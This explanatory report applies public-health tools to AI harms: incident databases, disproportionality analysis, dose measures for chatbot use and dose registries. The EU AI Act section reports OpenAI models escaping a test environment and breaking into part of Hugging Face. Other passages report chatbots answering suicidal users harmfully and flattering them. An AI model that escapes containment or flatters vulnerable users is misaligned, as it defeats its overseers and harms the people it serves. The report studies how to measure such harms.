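If the number of reported incidents doubles in a year, AI may have become twice as harmful, people may be using it twice as much, or journalists may be paying it twice as much attention. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that people who see only the count are likely to conclude that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only being used more.

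The share of harms reported can rise or fall. Public attention brings in more reports, but journalists may stop covering individual incidents once AI is routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that under-reporting is by far the larger effect. Attention can also generate more attention. Abraham and colleagues mention a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported on the post and called it a study in the headline.

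Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from use in one case: conversations in which an American user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that those entries covered two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that summarised problems across many users. The OECD monitor yielded 85 matches across both years, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

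They then made a separate estimate from usage figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it had published how often successive models responded as intended. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to all American users of all chatbots:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
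| Of these, conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. The incident databases showed only the rise. The estimate is rough because it assumes that companion chatbots popular with teenagers respond the same way as ChatGPT. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their figures, the probability that risk per conversation had fallen while use grew was only 59 per cent. The estimate also counts bad responses rather than injuries, so it does not show how many of these users came to harm.

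### A comparison with mandatory records

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where an incident database can be checked against better data. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and its total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", based on the level and trend of incidents. They did this separately with the AI Incident Database and the DMV's collision reports. The two sources gave the same label in 13 of 85 months, or 15.3 per cent.

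Some of those matches would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this. Suppose that two doctors each pick a tenth of their patients at random and declare them ill. They will agree about 82 per cent of the patients (81 per cent whom both call healthy and 1 per cent whom both call ill), although neither has examined anybody. Kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

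kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two doctors would have a kappa of about 0, and perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For the cars, Abraham and colleagues calculated that chance would produce 9.7 per cent agreement, so kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. The database was almost no help in predicting which phase the DMV's records would show.

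The comparison is somewhat harsh because the labels could not match in 46 of the 85 months, when the database had no incidents but California had collisions. But even in the other 39 months, only a third of the labels matched. The monthly counts were also barely correlated (r = 0.12), and allowing for late news coverage did not help much.

Abraham and colleagues learned more from the database by reading the reports. They used the places and companies mentioned to identify Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, and the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and its exit in 2023. They already knew the industry well, so this was not a blind test of what experts could discover. Still, it suggests that the reports are more useful for describing events than for counting them.

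Crashes are sudden and visible, and journalists like to cover them. If a database built from the news cannot track the trend in crashes, it is unlikely to detect a slight rise in depression. Few other AI systems have a denominator as good as miles driven, either. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to use the number of GitHub stars (programmers' bookmarks) on eight popular programs. After adjusting for stars and public interest, they found that the increase in incidents began in March 2022, about a year earlier than in the raw count. That date depends on how well stars reflect harmful use, and a star does not show that anyone used the program to deceive people.

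### Disproportionality analysis

Drug regulators have a similar problem. They receive millions of reports of suspected side effects, but the reports do not show how many people took each drug without trouble. Analysts can partly avoid the need for that number by using disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs.

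Here is how it might work for AI, with invented numbers:

| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other AI products | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

Delusions make up 3 per cent of the reports about chatbot A and 1 per cent of the reports about other products. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 3. Under a common rule in drug safety, a ratio of at least 2 counts as a signal if there are at least three reports and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. Chatbot A would meet all these conditions.

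The ratio is not a relative risk. A newspaper story about one user's delusions could prompt others to report the same thing, which would raise the ratio even if the product had not changed. Chatbot A might also attract people who were already unwell. An investigator would have to examine the individual reports and then look for another kind of evidence.

To use this method, analysts would need much more standardized AI reports. Each report would have to identify the product and version, describe the harm in agreed terms, and contain enough detail to remove duplicates. Analysts would also need many reports of ordinary complaints for comparison. The 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database range from car crashes to deepfake fraud, so most pairs of product and harm would have zero or one incident.

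Even a large and well-organised system would probably miss a slow, diffuse harm. If chatbot A raised the risk of depression by a twentieth and people reported every case, the ratio would be only about 1.05. Analysts could lower the threshold, but they would then have to investigate many combinations that reached it by chance. A harm that all chatbots cause equally is even harder to find. If depression rose from 2 to 4 per cent of the reports about every product, the ratio would still be 1.

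### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act has the broadest reporting rules. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, but a general chatbot or AI companion does not normally count.

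In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both apply to developers of the most advanced models. The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, gives their deadlines. A separate California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots. The main duties are as follows:

| Law | What companies must do | Deadline |
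|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Collect and analyse data on a system's performance | Throughout the system's lifetime |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive incidents |
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| California SB 243 | Report how often a companion chatbot referred users to crisis services | Every year from July 2027 |

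In Europe, Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the July amendments postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, so the two articles probably have little practical effect before then. Systems already on the market when those rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

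The European Commission's guidance on what counts as a serious incident is also late. It was due by August 2025, but the Commission opened a consultation on a draft that September, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), and a later Council of the EU document still lists the guidance as under preparation. Companies can expect a template for their monitoring plans by September 2027.

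In the invented example, heavy chatbot use adds 25,000 cases of depression to the 500,000 that would have occurred anyway. Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Even if the chatbot counted as high-risk, no single case would meet that condition, because the chatbot would have caused only one in 21 of them. A good study might establish the link for the whole group, but the study would then have detected the harm without any incident reports.

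Article 72 is better suited to slow harms because it requires providers to actively look for problems for as long as the system is in use. For example, a hiring system might reject older applicants slightly more often than equally qualified younger ones. No applicant could tell, but an employer's records contain applicants' ages and the decisions, so the provider could find the difference if it obtained them. Article 72 is less suited to detecting harms such as depression, because it concerns a system's performance and whether it still complies with the Act, and does not require providers to find out about users' health years later.

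The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the AI platform Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI informed the AI Office, but warns that similar incidents may not be reportable in future. If the Act may not cover every such break-in, even though each has a date and an obvious victim, it is unlikely to cover a gradual change in users' mental health.

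The two American laws on advanced models are narrower. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and they don't require the reports to be published. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The 25,000 cases of depression would not qualify because they arise separately and over a long time.

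California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, is the only one of these laws that will produce a regular count related to users' mental health, the number of crisis referrals. That number could rise because more people are in distress, because more people use the product, or because the software has become better at recognising distress. The law does not require operators to report how many users they have. Someone who slowly becomes depressed may never mention suicide to the chatbot, and so would not be counted.

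### What better reporting could add

There is a good case for better reporting even if it misses slow harms. Testers cannot anticipate everything people will do with a system, so a user's report may be the first sign of a problem. Reports also contain details that help researchers design studies. If many people wrote that they had stopped seeing friends after months with a companion chatbot, researchers could not calculate how common the problem was, but they would know to ask about friendships and record how long people had used the product. If companies also had to publish how many people in each age group used their products, analysts could at least tell whether a rise in reports reflected a growing problem or just more users.

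Stanford HAI cites social media to support its case. Platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically, so policymakers learned little until there was already a crisis over mental health. Policymakers did lack data, but adverse-event reports probably would not have filled the gap. Depression was common among teenagers before social media, and most teenagers used social media, so hundreds of thousands of individual reports could not have shown whether the platforms had made depression more common.

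Mengesha and colleagues accept this limit. For harms too diffuse or private for people to report, they recommend surveys and data from the companies. Researchers have also begun to search clinical records for harm from chatbots. This can work without anyone filing a report, but only if a doctor recorded that the patient had been using a chatbot.

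## What would count as a dose of AI

A doctor who notes that a patient uses a chatbot has recorded an exposure but not a dose, because the patient may ask for one recipe a week or spend every evening discussing a divorce. To look for a dose-response relationship, researchers need a number for each person that rises with whatever causes the harm. Radiation specialists took about fifty years to develop such a number.

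### How radiation specialists built a dose

In the early twentieth century, many doctors measured X-ray doses as fractions of the amount that reddened skin. That amount varied with the patient's skin and the doctor's judgment of redness. The roentgen, adopted internationally in 1928, replaced this standard with a physical measurement of the rays in air. Physicists later introduced units such as the gray to measure the energy the body absorbs.

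Energy alone is a poor measure of harm. A whole-body dose of 4 gray would kill about half of the people exposed if they were not treated, yet it would warm them by only about a thousandth of a degree. Some kinds of radiation also do more damage than others for the same energy. Alpha particles, which radon gas emits, release their energy along a very short track, causing concentrated damage that cells have difficulty repairing. The ICRP gives alpha particles a weight of 20 and X-rays a weight of 1, based on comparisons of the doses of different radiations that did equal damage to cells and laboratory animals.

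A second set of weights covers the organs. The lungs, breasts, stomach, colon and bone marrow each have a weight of 0.12, the liver and thyroid 0.04, and the skin and brain 0.01. With the remaining organs, the weights add up to 1. The effective dose is a sum over all organs:

effective dose = sum of (organ weight × radiation weight × absorbed dose)

Suppose a fluoroscopy gives the lungs and breasts 50 milligray each and, for simplicity, nothing to the rest of the body. The effective dose is (0.12 × 1 × 50) + (0.12 × 1 × 50), or 12 mSv. The same 50 milligray to every organ would give 50 mSv.

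The organ weights come mainly from cancer rates among the atomic bomb survivors, and the ICRP changes them when the evidence changes. In 2007 it raised the weight for the breast from 0.05 to 0.12 because longer follow-up had shown more breast cancer, and it cut the weight for the ovaries and testes from 0.20 to 0.08 because the estimated risk of inherited disease had fallen. Older measurements in gray were still valid, and anyone who had kept them could multiply them by the new weights.

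Workers who handle radiation wear a badge that records their dose. Early badges held photographic film that darkened with exposure, and many modern ones hold a crystal that stores some of the energy and later releases it as light. A badge measures radiation at one point on the chest, not in each organ, so its reading is a stand-in for the effective dose. It works well if the radiation reaches the body evenly, but less well for a doctor in a lead apron, who may need one badge under the apron and another at the collar.

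### From a count of X-rays to a dose

The tuberculosis patients in Canada wore no radiation badges, so Mackenzie had to rely on a count of their fluoroscopies. The files also gave only the number of ordinary chest films.

To turn such a number into a dose, Kocher and colleagues needed the voltage of the X-ray tube, the thickness of aluminium in front of it, the current multiplied by the exposure time, and the distance to the patient's skin. From these they calculated the dose in air where the beam entered the body, which they converted into doses to the lungs, breasts, heart and bone marrow using computer models of people of different ages and both sexes. The voltage before 1949 could have been anything from 50 to 80 kilovolts, so they carried a range of values through the calculation. The result for small children could be wrong by up to a factor of four.

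The conversion was possible because the physics of X-rays had not changed since 1930 and manufacturers' manuals had survived. A count of chatbot sessions from 2026 will be much harder to convert into a dose unless someone also records what the chatbot was like.

### Possible counterparts for AI

Each step in the radiation system has a rough counterpart for AI:

| Radiation | Possible counterpart for AI | Main obstacle |
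|---|---|---|
| Energy absorbed per kilogram | Hours, messages or words | These rank users differently |
| Weight for the type of radiation | Weight for the type of response, such as flattery or finished work | Nobody knows how harmful each type is |
| Weight for the organ | Weight for what is affected, such as mood or a skill | Nobody knows how sensitive each is |
| Badge | Log on a device or in a user's account | People use several devices and products |

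The largest gap is the lack of weights for different uses of AI. The ICRP could set its weights for radiation only because researchers had already compared cancer rates with doses in gray. For AI, counting an hour of emotional conversation as five hours of programming would be a guess today. Researchers therefore have to begin with unweighted measures and detailed descriptions of use.

Parikh and colleagues propose what such a description should contain. They borrow the distinction between ambient and personal exposure from research on air pollution, where the ambient level is the concentration in a city's air and personal exposure is what one resident breathes in. Personal exposure to AI is a person's own use of it, which they describe along five dimensions:

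- access, meaning devices, an internet connection and the skill to use them
- tools, or which AI systems the person uses and through which channels
- intensity, or how often and for how long, and whether use is growing
- purpose, such as work, health advice or emotional support
- dependency, or how much the person relies on AI

A 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults illustrates the framework. Of those without a high school diploma, 73 per cent rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 per cent of those with a bachelor's degree. Use for health followed a different pattern, with Black adults reporting the most, at 30 per cent against 17 per cent overall, although the subgroups were small. Education also affects health through income and work, so a study that compared heavy and light users without adjusting for education could easily make AI look healthier than it is.

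Dependency is awkward to count as part of a dose because it may also be a harm. If a researcher includes it in the measure of exposure and then finds that highly exposed people are dependent on AI, the result is partly true by definition. The term is also broad. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* sorts research on "problematic AI use" into compulsive use, over-reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. It would be safer to define exposure by how people use AI and to measure dependency separately, as an outcome.

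Ambient exposure reaches people who have never opened a chatbot. An algorithm may determine how long they wait in an emergency department, whether an insurer pays their claim, and which posts they see. A log on a person's own phone would not show the first two. Parikh and colleagues suggest describing the institutional side of this exposure by the regulations that apply, the platform's policies and the properties of the model. A researcher might record the date each hospital in a region introduced an AI system, much as an air pollution researcher uses one monitoring station for a whole district. That method gives everyone in the district the same estimated dose, even if their actual exposures differ.

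### Hours, messages, delegation and behaviours

Time is the simplest measure of personal use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects, measures use in minutes a day rather than messages because people often put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time when speaking. Individual participants averaged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day. The AI company Anthropic puts average use of its programming tool, Claude Code, at 20 hours a week, or about 170 minutes a day. Measured in time, the average Claude Code user's dose is six times that of the trial's heaviest user. Time spent using AI is also becoming harder to define, since a programming agent can work for an hour while its user is away.

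For loss of skill, the share of work that a person hands over is probably more relevant than time. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rated about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026 on a five-level scale, from the AI acting alone to the human keeping complete control. The human led and the AI assisted in 72 per cent of conversations. The AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18 per cent overall, and in 59 per cent of those for making presentations.

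These are shares of conversations. The share of their decisions that a person delegates to AI would be much harder to obtain, because a researcher would also have to know what the person did without AI. Someone who asks Claude to handle one tax question a year and does everything else unaided would appear in the logs as delegating all of their work.

A third approach is to count specified behaviours in the conversations. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 automatic classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation. Five detect broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. The model answers narrower questions, such as whether the user seeks support or the chatbot calls the user by a pet name, only when a related theme is detected. Limiting the questions in this way made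 it practical to run about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, linked the results to internal user identifiers and calculated the proportion of each user's conversations that a classifier had flagged. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Their method is the closest existing equivalent to a radiation badge, although it covered only one product. A conversation is flagged if any message in it is, so false alarms are more likely in long conversations. A proportion can also mislead, because a user with 2 emotional conversations out of 4 scores 50 per cent, while a user with 50 out of 500 scores 10 per cent but has had 25 times as many.

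It matters whose behaviour the classifier counts. Twelve of the narrower classifiers examine the user's messages, six examine the chatbot's, and two examine an exchange between them. Flattery from the chatbot reaches the user, as X-rays do. A lonely message from the user may be a sign of harm, but the user may have been lonely before ever trying a chatbot. A dose built from users' messages would therefore be highest among people who were already unwell.

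Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Who's in Charge?* and rated the potential for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They assessed whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over a personal decision. They mostly could not tell whether any of this had happened, because privacy rules limited them to single conversations and people's later actions seldom appear in a chat. Their ratings are closer to a measure of exposure than a count of injuries.

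### Two users with equal hours

Suppose that Anna and Ben each use a chatbot for ten hours a week. Anna is a programmer who gives it most of her coding. Ben's marriage is ending, and he asks it every night whether he is a bad person and whether things will improve. With invented numbers, their weeks look like this:

| Measure | Anna | Ben | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 10 | 10 | Neither |
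| Decisions handed to the chatbot | 120 of 200 (60%) | 15 of 150 (10%) | Anna |
| Replies that reassure or flatter | 5 | 180 | Ben |

A study of lost programming skill should assign Anna a higher dose than Ben, while a study of emotional dependence should do the reverse. A study that recorded only their hours of use would assign them the same dose. If it also averaged Anna's mood with Ben's, it might miss a harm confined to people like Ben.

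Combining the measures into one score requires an arbitrary choice of how much each one counts, which can change who ranks higher. Adding the decisions to the reassuring replies gives Anna 125 and Ben 195, but counting each decision twice gives Anna 245 and Ben 210. The ICRP avoids such arbitrary choices by converting cancers of different organs to a common scale, which takes account of how often each cancer kills and how many years of life are lost to it. A similar scale for AI would require knowing how much lost skill is as bad as a month of depression, which nobody has established.

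Even a good measure of dose would not show that the chatbot had harmed Ben. He sought reassurance because he was already in distress, just as sicker tuberculosis patients probably had more fluoroscopies. Researchers would need to know how distressed he was before he started using the chatbot.

### How well people report their own use

A survey is the cheapest way to measure use, and the only common one that includes people who use no AI. Its accuracy depends on the question. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared 24 donated chat histories with survey answers from 24 people who had agreed to donate data. Minutes per session and activity on a typical day were similar in both, and the survey showed only about 2.5 more sessions a week than the logs. But typical prompts were 54 percentage points more likely to be a paragraph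 long in the survey, while one-line prompts were 42 points more common in the logs. The median number of kinds of task was also higher in the logs, at four compared with two in the survey.

This evidence suggests that people can report roughly how much they use a chatbot but not how they use it. The evidence is weak, though, because Voncken did not link each person's answers to their history. The groups could have looked the same even if half the respondents overestimated their use and half underestimated it.

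*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared individual users' reported and logged use of the video app TikTok. For about 60 per cent of users, logged time fell within the range they had reported, with a 25 per cent margin, and nearly all the others had overestimated their time. Users tended to underestimate how often they opened the app. The correlation between reported and logged use was low to moderate, which makes it hard to rank users by dose from their own reports.

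People may also not notice small uses of AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54 per cent of participants did when given the task. 21 per cent used AI to work out what day it will be two days after Monday. Somebody with this habit could truthfully report using AI for difficult work and leave out most of their uses of it.

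Errors in the dose affect the estimated harm. If random error accounts for half the variation in reported hours, an excess relative risk of 0.05 for each daily hour will look like about 0.025. Errors that depend on health are worse. A depressed person may remember more evenings with a chatbot than a healthy person with the same history, just as the person with a tumour thinks back to childhood shoe shopping.

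### Device logs and donated chats

Software on a phone or computer can record use as it happens. Pew Research Center (2025) logged the web pages that a panel of Americans visited and used a trained model to identify those that dealt with AI. About six in ten of the panel had an AI-written summary appear in their search results. Many of them had only typed a search, so this is one of the few measurements of something close to ambient exposure. The logs covered only browsers on registered devices, so they missed apps and probably most work computers. They also recorded only that a summary appeared on the screen, not whether anybody read it.

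Chat histories contain much more detail. European law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) asked participants to request theirs and donate it. The files list every message with its time and the model that answered. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses a larger collection of ChatGPT and Gemini histories, bought from 2,626 Americans. They wrote more than 1.1 million prompts between July and October 2025, an average of about three and a half per person per day, which is enough to estimate a personal dose over those four months.

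Donated histories have another advantage if the chats took place before researchers asked for them. *ShareChat* (2025) raises the concern that people may behave differently when they know a researcher is collecting their conversations. The widely used WildChat collection has this weakness, because its users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers keep their conversations.

Donors may also differ from other users, and the findings on this are mixed. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), donors and non-donors both sent a median of 1.18 messages a day, but all of them were established ChatGPT users who had already agreed to take part in research. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found larger differences among users of the companion service Character.AI. The 237 who donated their chats were more likely to be single and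 disclosed more about themselves, and people with higher well-being were less likely to donate. A study of depression based on such donations would therefore start with a group whose well-being was lower than that of users overall. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they could only adjust for differences they had measured.

Public collections of chatbot conversations include too few from each person to replace donations from a panel. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* reports that the AI Observatory, a project by researchers at MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, pools seven datasets with 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users. That is about five conversations per person, which is enough to study what people ask chatbots but not how much any one of them uses a chatbot.

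### What company logs can measure

Companies have the most complete records of their own products. Outsiders have had to rely on what the companies publish. Anka Reuel, one of the AI Observatory's leaders, told Guo, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Three outside groups, including the Stanford team of Shao and colleagues, wrote questions about users' conversations. Claude answered the questions for about 250,000 conversations per group, and the groups received only totals and summaries.

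Nobody reads the conversations, which protects privacy but makes errors hard to find. Anthropic reports that some questions worked well on WildChat, where the researchers could check the answers, but produced misleading categories with real Claude users. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), it warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. Claude also tends to exaggerate in its summaries, so ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises against using the summaries to estimate how common a harm is and recommends fixed categories with an option for "nothing notable".

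Fixed categories still need checking. Shao and colleagues tested each of their questions on ten WildChat conversations. Claude's answers initially matched the researchers' in 56 per cent of cases, and the team rewrote the instructions until they matched in all ten conversations. A perfect score on ten new conversations would still be compatible with an error rate of about one in four, and this score is weaker evidence because the team had used the same ten to improve the instructions. Errors of that size would probably not overturn the broad finding that people usually lead the work, but they might account for a difference of 5 per cent between two groups of users.

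The greater limitation for measuring dose is that each of Anthropic's studies drew a new random sample of conversations and did not follow users over time. The OpenAI study shows that a company can calculate a rate for each user without anyone reading the chats, so this limitation has more to do with policy and privacy than technology. But even a perfect record from one company would leave out the same person's use of competitors' chatbots.

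### Products that change and adapt

An hour with ChatGPT may change with the next update, whereas a gray is the same quantity today as it was in 1949. Parikh and colleagues list this among the properties that set AI apart from other exposures. Recording the date and model version helps only if somebody knows how the versions differed. Mackenzie could ask a physicist to measure an old type of fluoroscope years after the sanatoria had used it. A developer could provide similar measurements by running the same few thousand test conversations through every version before retiring it, and publishing how often the replies flattered the user or endorsed a false belief. Researchers could then combine those rates with a person's history of use to estimate a dose, much as Kocher and colleagues combined a count of films with typical machine settings.

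The estimate would be rough because chatbots also adapt to their users. Two people who use the same version for the same time may receive very different answers, which Parikh and colleagues point out breaks the usual assumption that everyone in an exposed group has had the same treatment. X-ray operators also adjusted the dose to the patient. Under one General Electric manual that Kocher and colleagues consulted, they were to nearly double the product of current and time for the thickest chests. But chatbots don't adapt according to a simple, printed rule like that one. Counting the replies a person actually received avoids much of this difficulty, which is a strong reason to measure behaviours rather than hours. It does not remove the feedback that gives more flattery to users who welcome it.

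Another objection is that doses of AI may not add up as radiation doses do. Under the linear no-threshold model, two doses of 10 mSv carry the same cancer risk as one of 20 mSv, so a worker's yearly total is a sensible summary. But if a little chatbot use is good for people and a lot is bad, someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every day and someone who does so for seven hours every Sunday might experience opposite effects, despite having the same weekly total. Researchers can still measure such use, but they need to keep the daily pattern in their data and avoid assuming that effects are proportional to use.

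### Separate measures for separate harms

AI may never have a single unit of dose like the sievert. A unit that covered lost skills, depression and false beliefs would need a weight for each, and these harms may have nothing in common except that they come from the same product.

Radiation research suggests that the lack of a single measure of AI dose matters less than it seems. Doctors assess the risk of a burn from the dose to the skin, not from the effective dose. Miller and colleagues compared deaths from breast cancer with the dose to the breast, and Tran and colleagues used the dose to the lung in their study of heart disease. The ICRP itself advises against using effective dose in epidemiological studies. Effective dose lets regulators set one limit for workers whose exposures differ, and they needed it only after other researchers had found the harms organ by organ.

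AI researchers could work in the same way. A study of programming skill could measure the share of coding tasks that people hand over to AI. A study of emotional dependence could count reassuring replies, and one of false beliefs could count replies that agree with a user's mistaken claim. Researchers would need to test the accuracy of each measure separately, but they would not need to be able to convert one measure into another.

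Using separate measures makes chance findings more likely. With 20 measures of use and 10 possible harms, there are 200 combinations, and about ten will look statistically significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. Researchers can limit this by naming the measure and the harm before they see the results. Separate measures would also make it difficult for regulators to set a general limit on exposure, since a cap on hours would restrict Anna as much as Ben.

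Researchers can choose the measure of dose later if the underlying details are kept. A researcher in 2040 could count a behaviour that nobody thinks important today by using a dated history that includes the model version and the replies, but not by using a record of hours alone.

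## Dose registries and how one for AI could work

A dated history is useful only if somebody keeps it for decades and can match it with the same person's later health. Radiation protection does this with dose registries, which record workers' doses long before anyone knows who will fall ill. Canada's registry has operated since 1951. It holds records on about one million people, more than 170,000 of them current workers, according to Health Canada's *National Dose Registry*.

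### One worker's record

Suppose Marie becomes a dental assistant in Halifax in 2026. Her clinic gives her a badge with a barcode linked to her name. After about three months, the badge goes back to Health Canada, where a machine reads it. Technologists subtract the share from natural radiation, as Health Canada's *The Journey of a Dosimeter* (2023) explains, and the rest is Marie's occupational dose. The department handles more than 600,000 badges a year.

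The dose then goes to the national registry. Health Canada's *Guidelines for Making Changes to Dose-Related Information in the National Dose Registry* require the dose of anyone who works with X-rays to be accompanied by their given name, surname and any previous surname, Social Insurance Number, sex, job category, and date and place of birth. For nuclear energy workers, the Government of Canada's *Radiation Protection Regulations* (2021) add exposure to the decay products of radon. Neither list includes anything about health. Most of the fields identify the worker, so if Marie changes her name and moves to a hospital in Ontario, her new readings are still added to her old ones. She can look up her whole history online, and a new employer normally has to ask her for it.

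In the 2060s, researchers may match Marie's record with the national registers of cancers and deaths to see whether dental workers with higher doses developed more cancer. Zielinski, Garner and colleagues, in *Decreases in Occupational Exposure to Ionizing Radiation among Canadian Dental Workers*, did this for 42,175 people with doses recorded between 1951 and 1987. They found 656 cancers, fewer than the 751 expected from national rates. Melanoma was the exception, with 50 cases against 34 expected. They thought sunlight was a more likely cause than X-rays, and they had looked at so many types of cancer that one could easily have stood out by chance.

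The study could hardly have found an effect of radiation. The workers' average recorded career dose was 0.31 mSv, about the same as three chest X-rays. At the rate RERF estimates for the atomic bomb survivors, that dose would raise the risk of a fatal cancer by less than 0.02 per cent.

### Matching two files

Record linkage is simple when both files contain the same identification number. Without one, researchers must use names and dates, which may contain errors. *Occupational disease risks in natural resource-based industries* describes how Ontario's surveillance system links records for 2.36 million workers. The system first looks for records that agree exactly on full name, sex and date of birth. For the rest, it uses probabilistic linkage, which accepts a partial match if the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

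The chance of matching Marie to the wrong person depends on how much detail the records contain. Suppose that a death register covers 10 million people. Half of them share her sex and about one in 20,000 shares her date of birth, so about 250 people would match on both. If one person in 1,000 shares her surname, adding it reduces the expected number of false candidates to 0.25. Adding a given name or place of birth would usually rule out any that remain.

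Mistakes in linkage affect some results more than others. If researchers miss a tenth of deaths at every level of dose, the ratio of death rates between high and low doses stays the same, but the workers as a group look healthier than they are. This may have happened with the dental workers. They had 558 deaths, about half the 1,059 expected, and their deaths from accidents were also less than half the expected number, which X-rays can't explain. Dental workers may live more safely than average, but researchers could also have missed some deaths because many of the 33,124 women in the file had probably changed their surnames.

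The American registry, the Radiation Exposure Information and Reporting System (REIRS), has a similar weakness. Employers report the doses, usually identifying each worker by Social Security number. Brock (2023), in *Privacy Impact Assessment Radiation Exposure Information and Reporting System (REIRS)*, explains that if a worker's report lacks an identifying number, the registry creates a new one, so the report isn't linked to the worker's earlier and later doses.

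### Nuclear workers in three countries

Nuclear workers receive higher doses than dental assistants, and researchers have pooled nuclear workers' records to measure the effect of low doses accumulated over years. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) combines data on 309,932 people from France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British data come from the National Registry for Radiation Workers, which began in 1976 but includes people who worked as early as the 1940s, because their employers had kept the badge readings. The researchers got the French and American data from employers and individual nuclear sites.

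The researchers followed the workers for an average of 34.6 years through death registers, tax files and social security records, and lost track of fewer than 2 per cent. The specialists who copied out the old badge readings did not know which workers had died of cancer, so they could not unconsciously look harder for high doses among the dead (Daniels, Bertke and colleagues, 2024, *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality*). The researchers then corrected the readings for known faults in each type of badge.

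There were 28,089 deaths from solid cancers. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, estimated the excess relative risk for all the workers and for several subgroups:

| Deaths included | Excess relative risk per gray (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| All solid cancers | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.77) |
| Solid cancers except lung | 0.46 (0.18 to 0.76) |
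| Solid cancers, doses up to 0.1 Gy only | 1.12 (0.45 to 1.80) |
| Solid cancers, workers hired before 1958 | 0.20 (−0.07 to 0.49) |
| Solid cancers, workers hired from 1958 | 1.22 (0.74 to 1.72) |

The main estimate, an excess relative risk of 0.52 per gray, is somewhat higher than the 0.32 for comparable male survivors of the atomic bombs, but the two are statistically compatible. The average worker received 17.7 milligray, which at that rate means a relative risk of about 1.009.

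The registries did not record smoking, so Richardson and colleagues looked for its effects indirectly. If workers with higher doses also smoked more, they should have died more often of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that smoking causes and low doses of radiation are not known to cause. The study found little sign of this (0.12 per gray, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.68). The interval is too wide to rule out some confounding by smoking, but the result for cancers other than lung cancer also suggests there was little.

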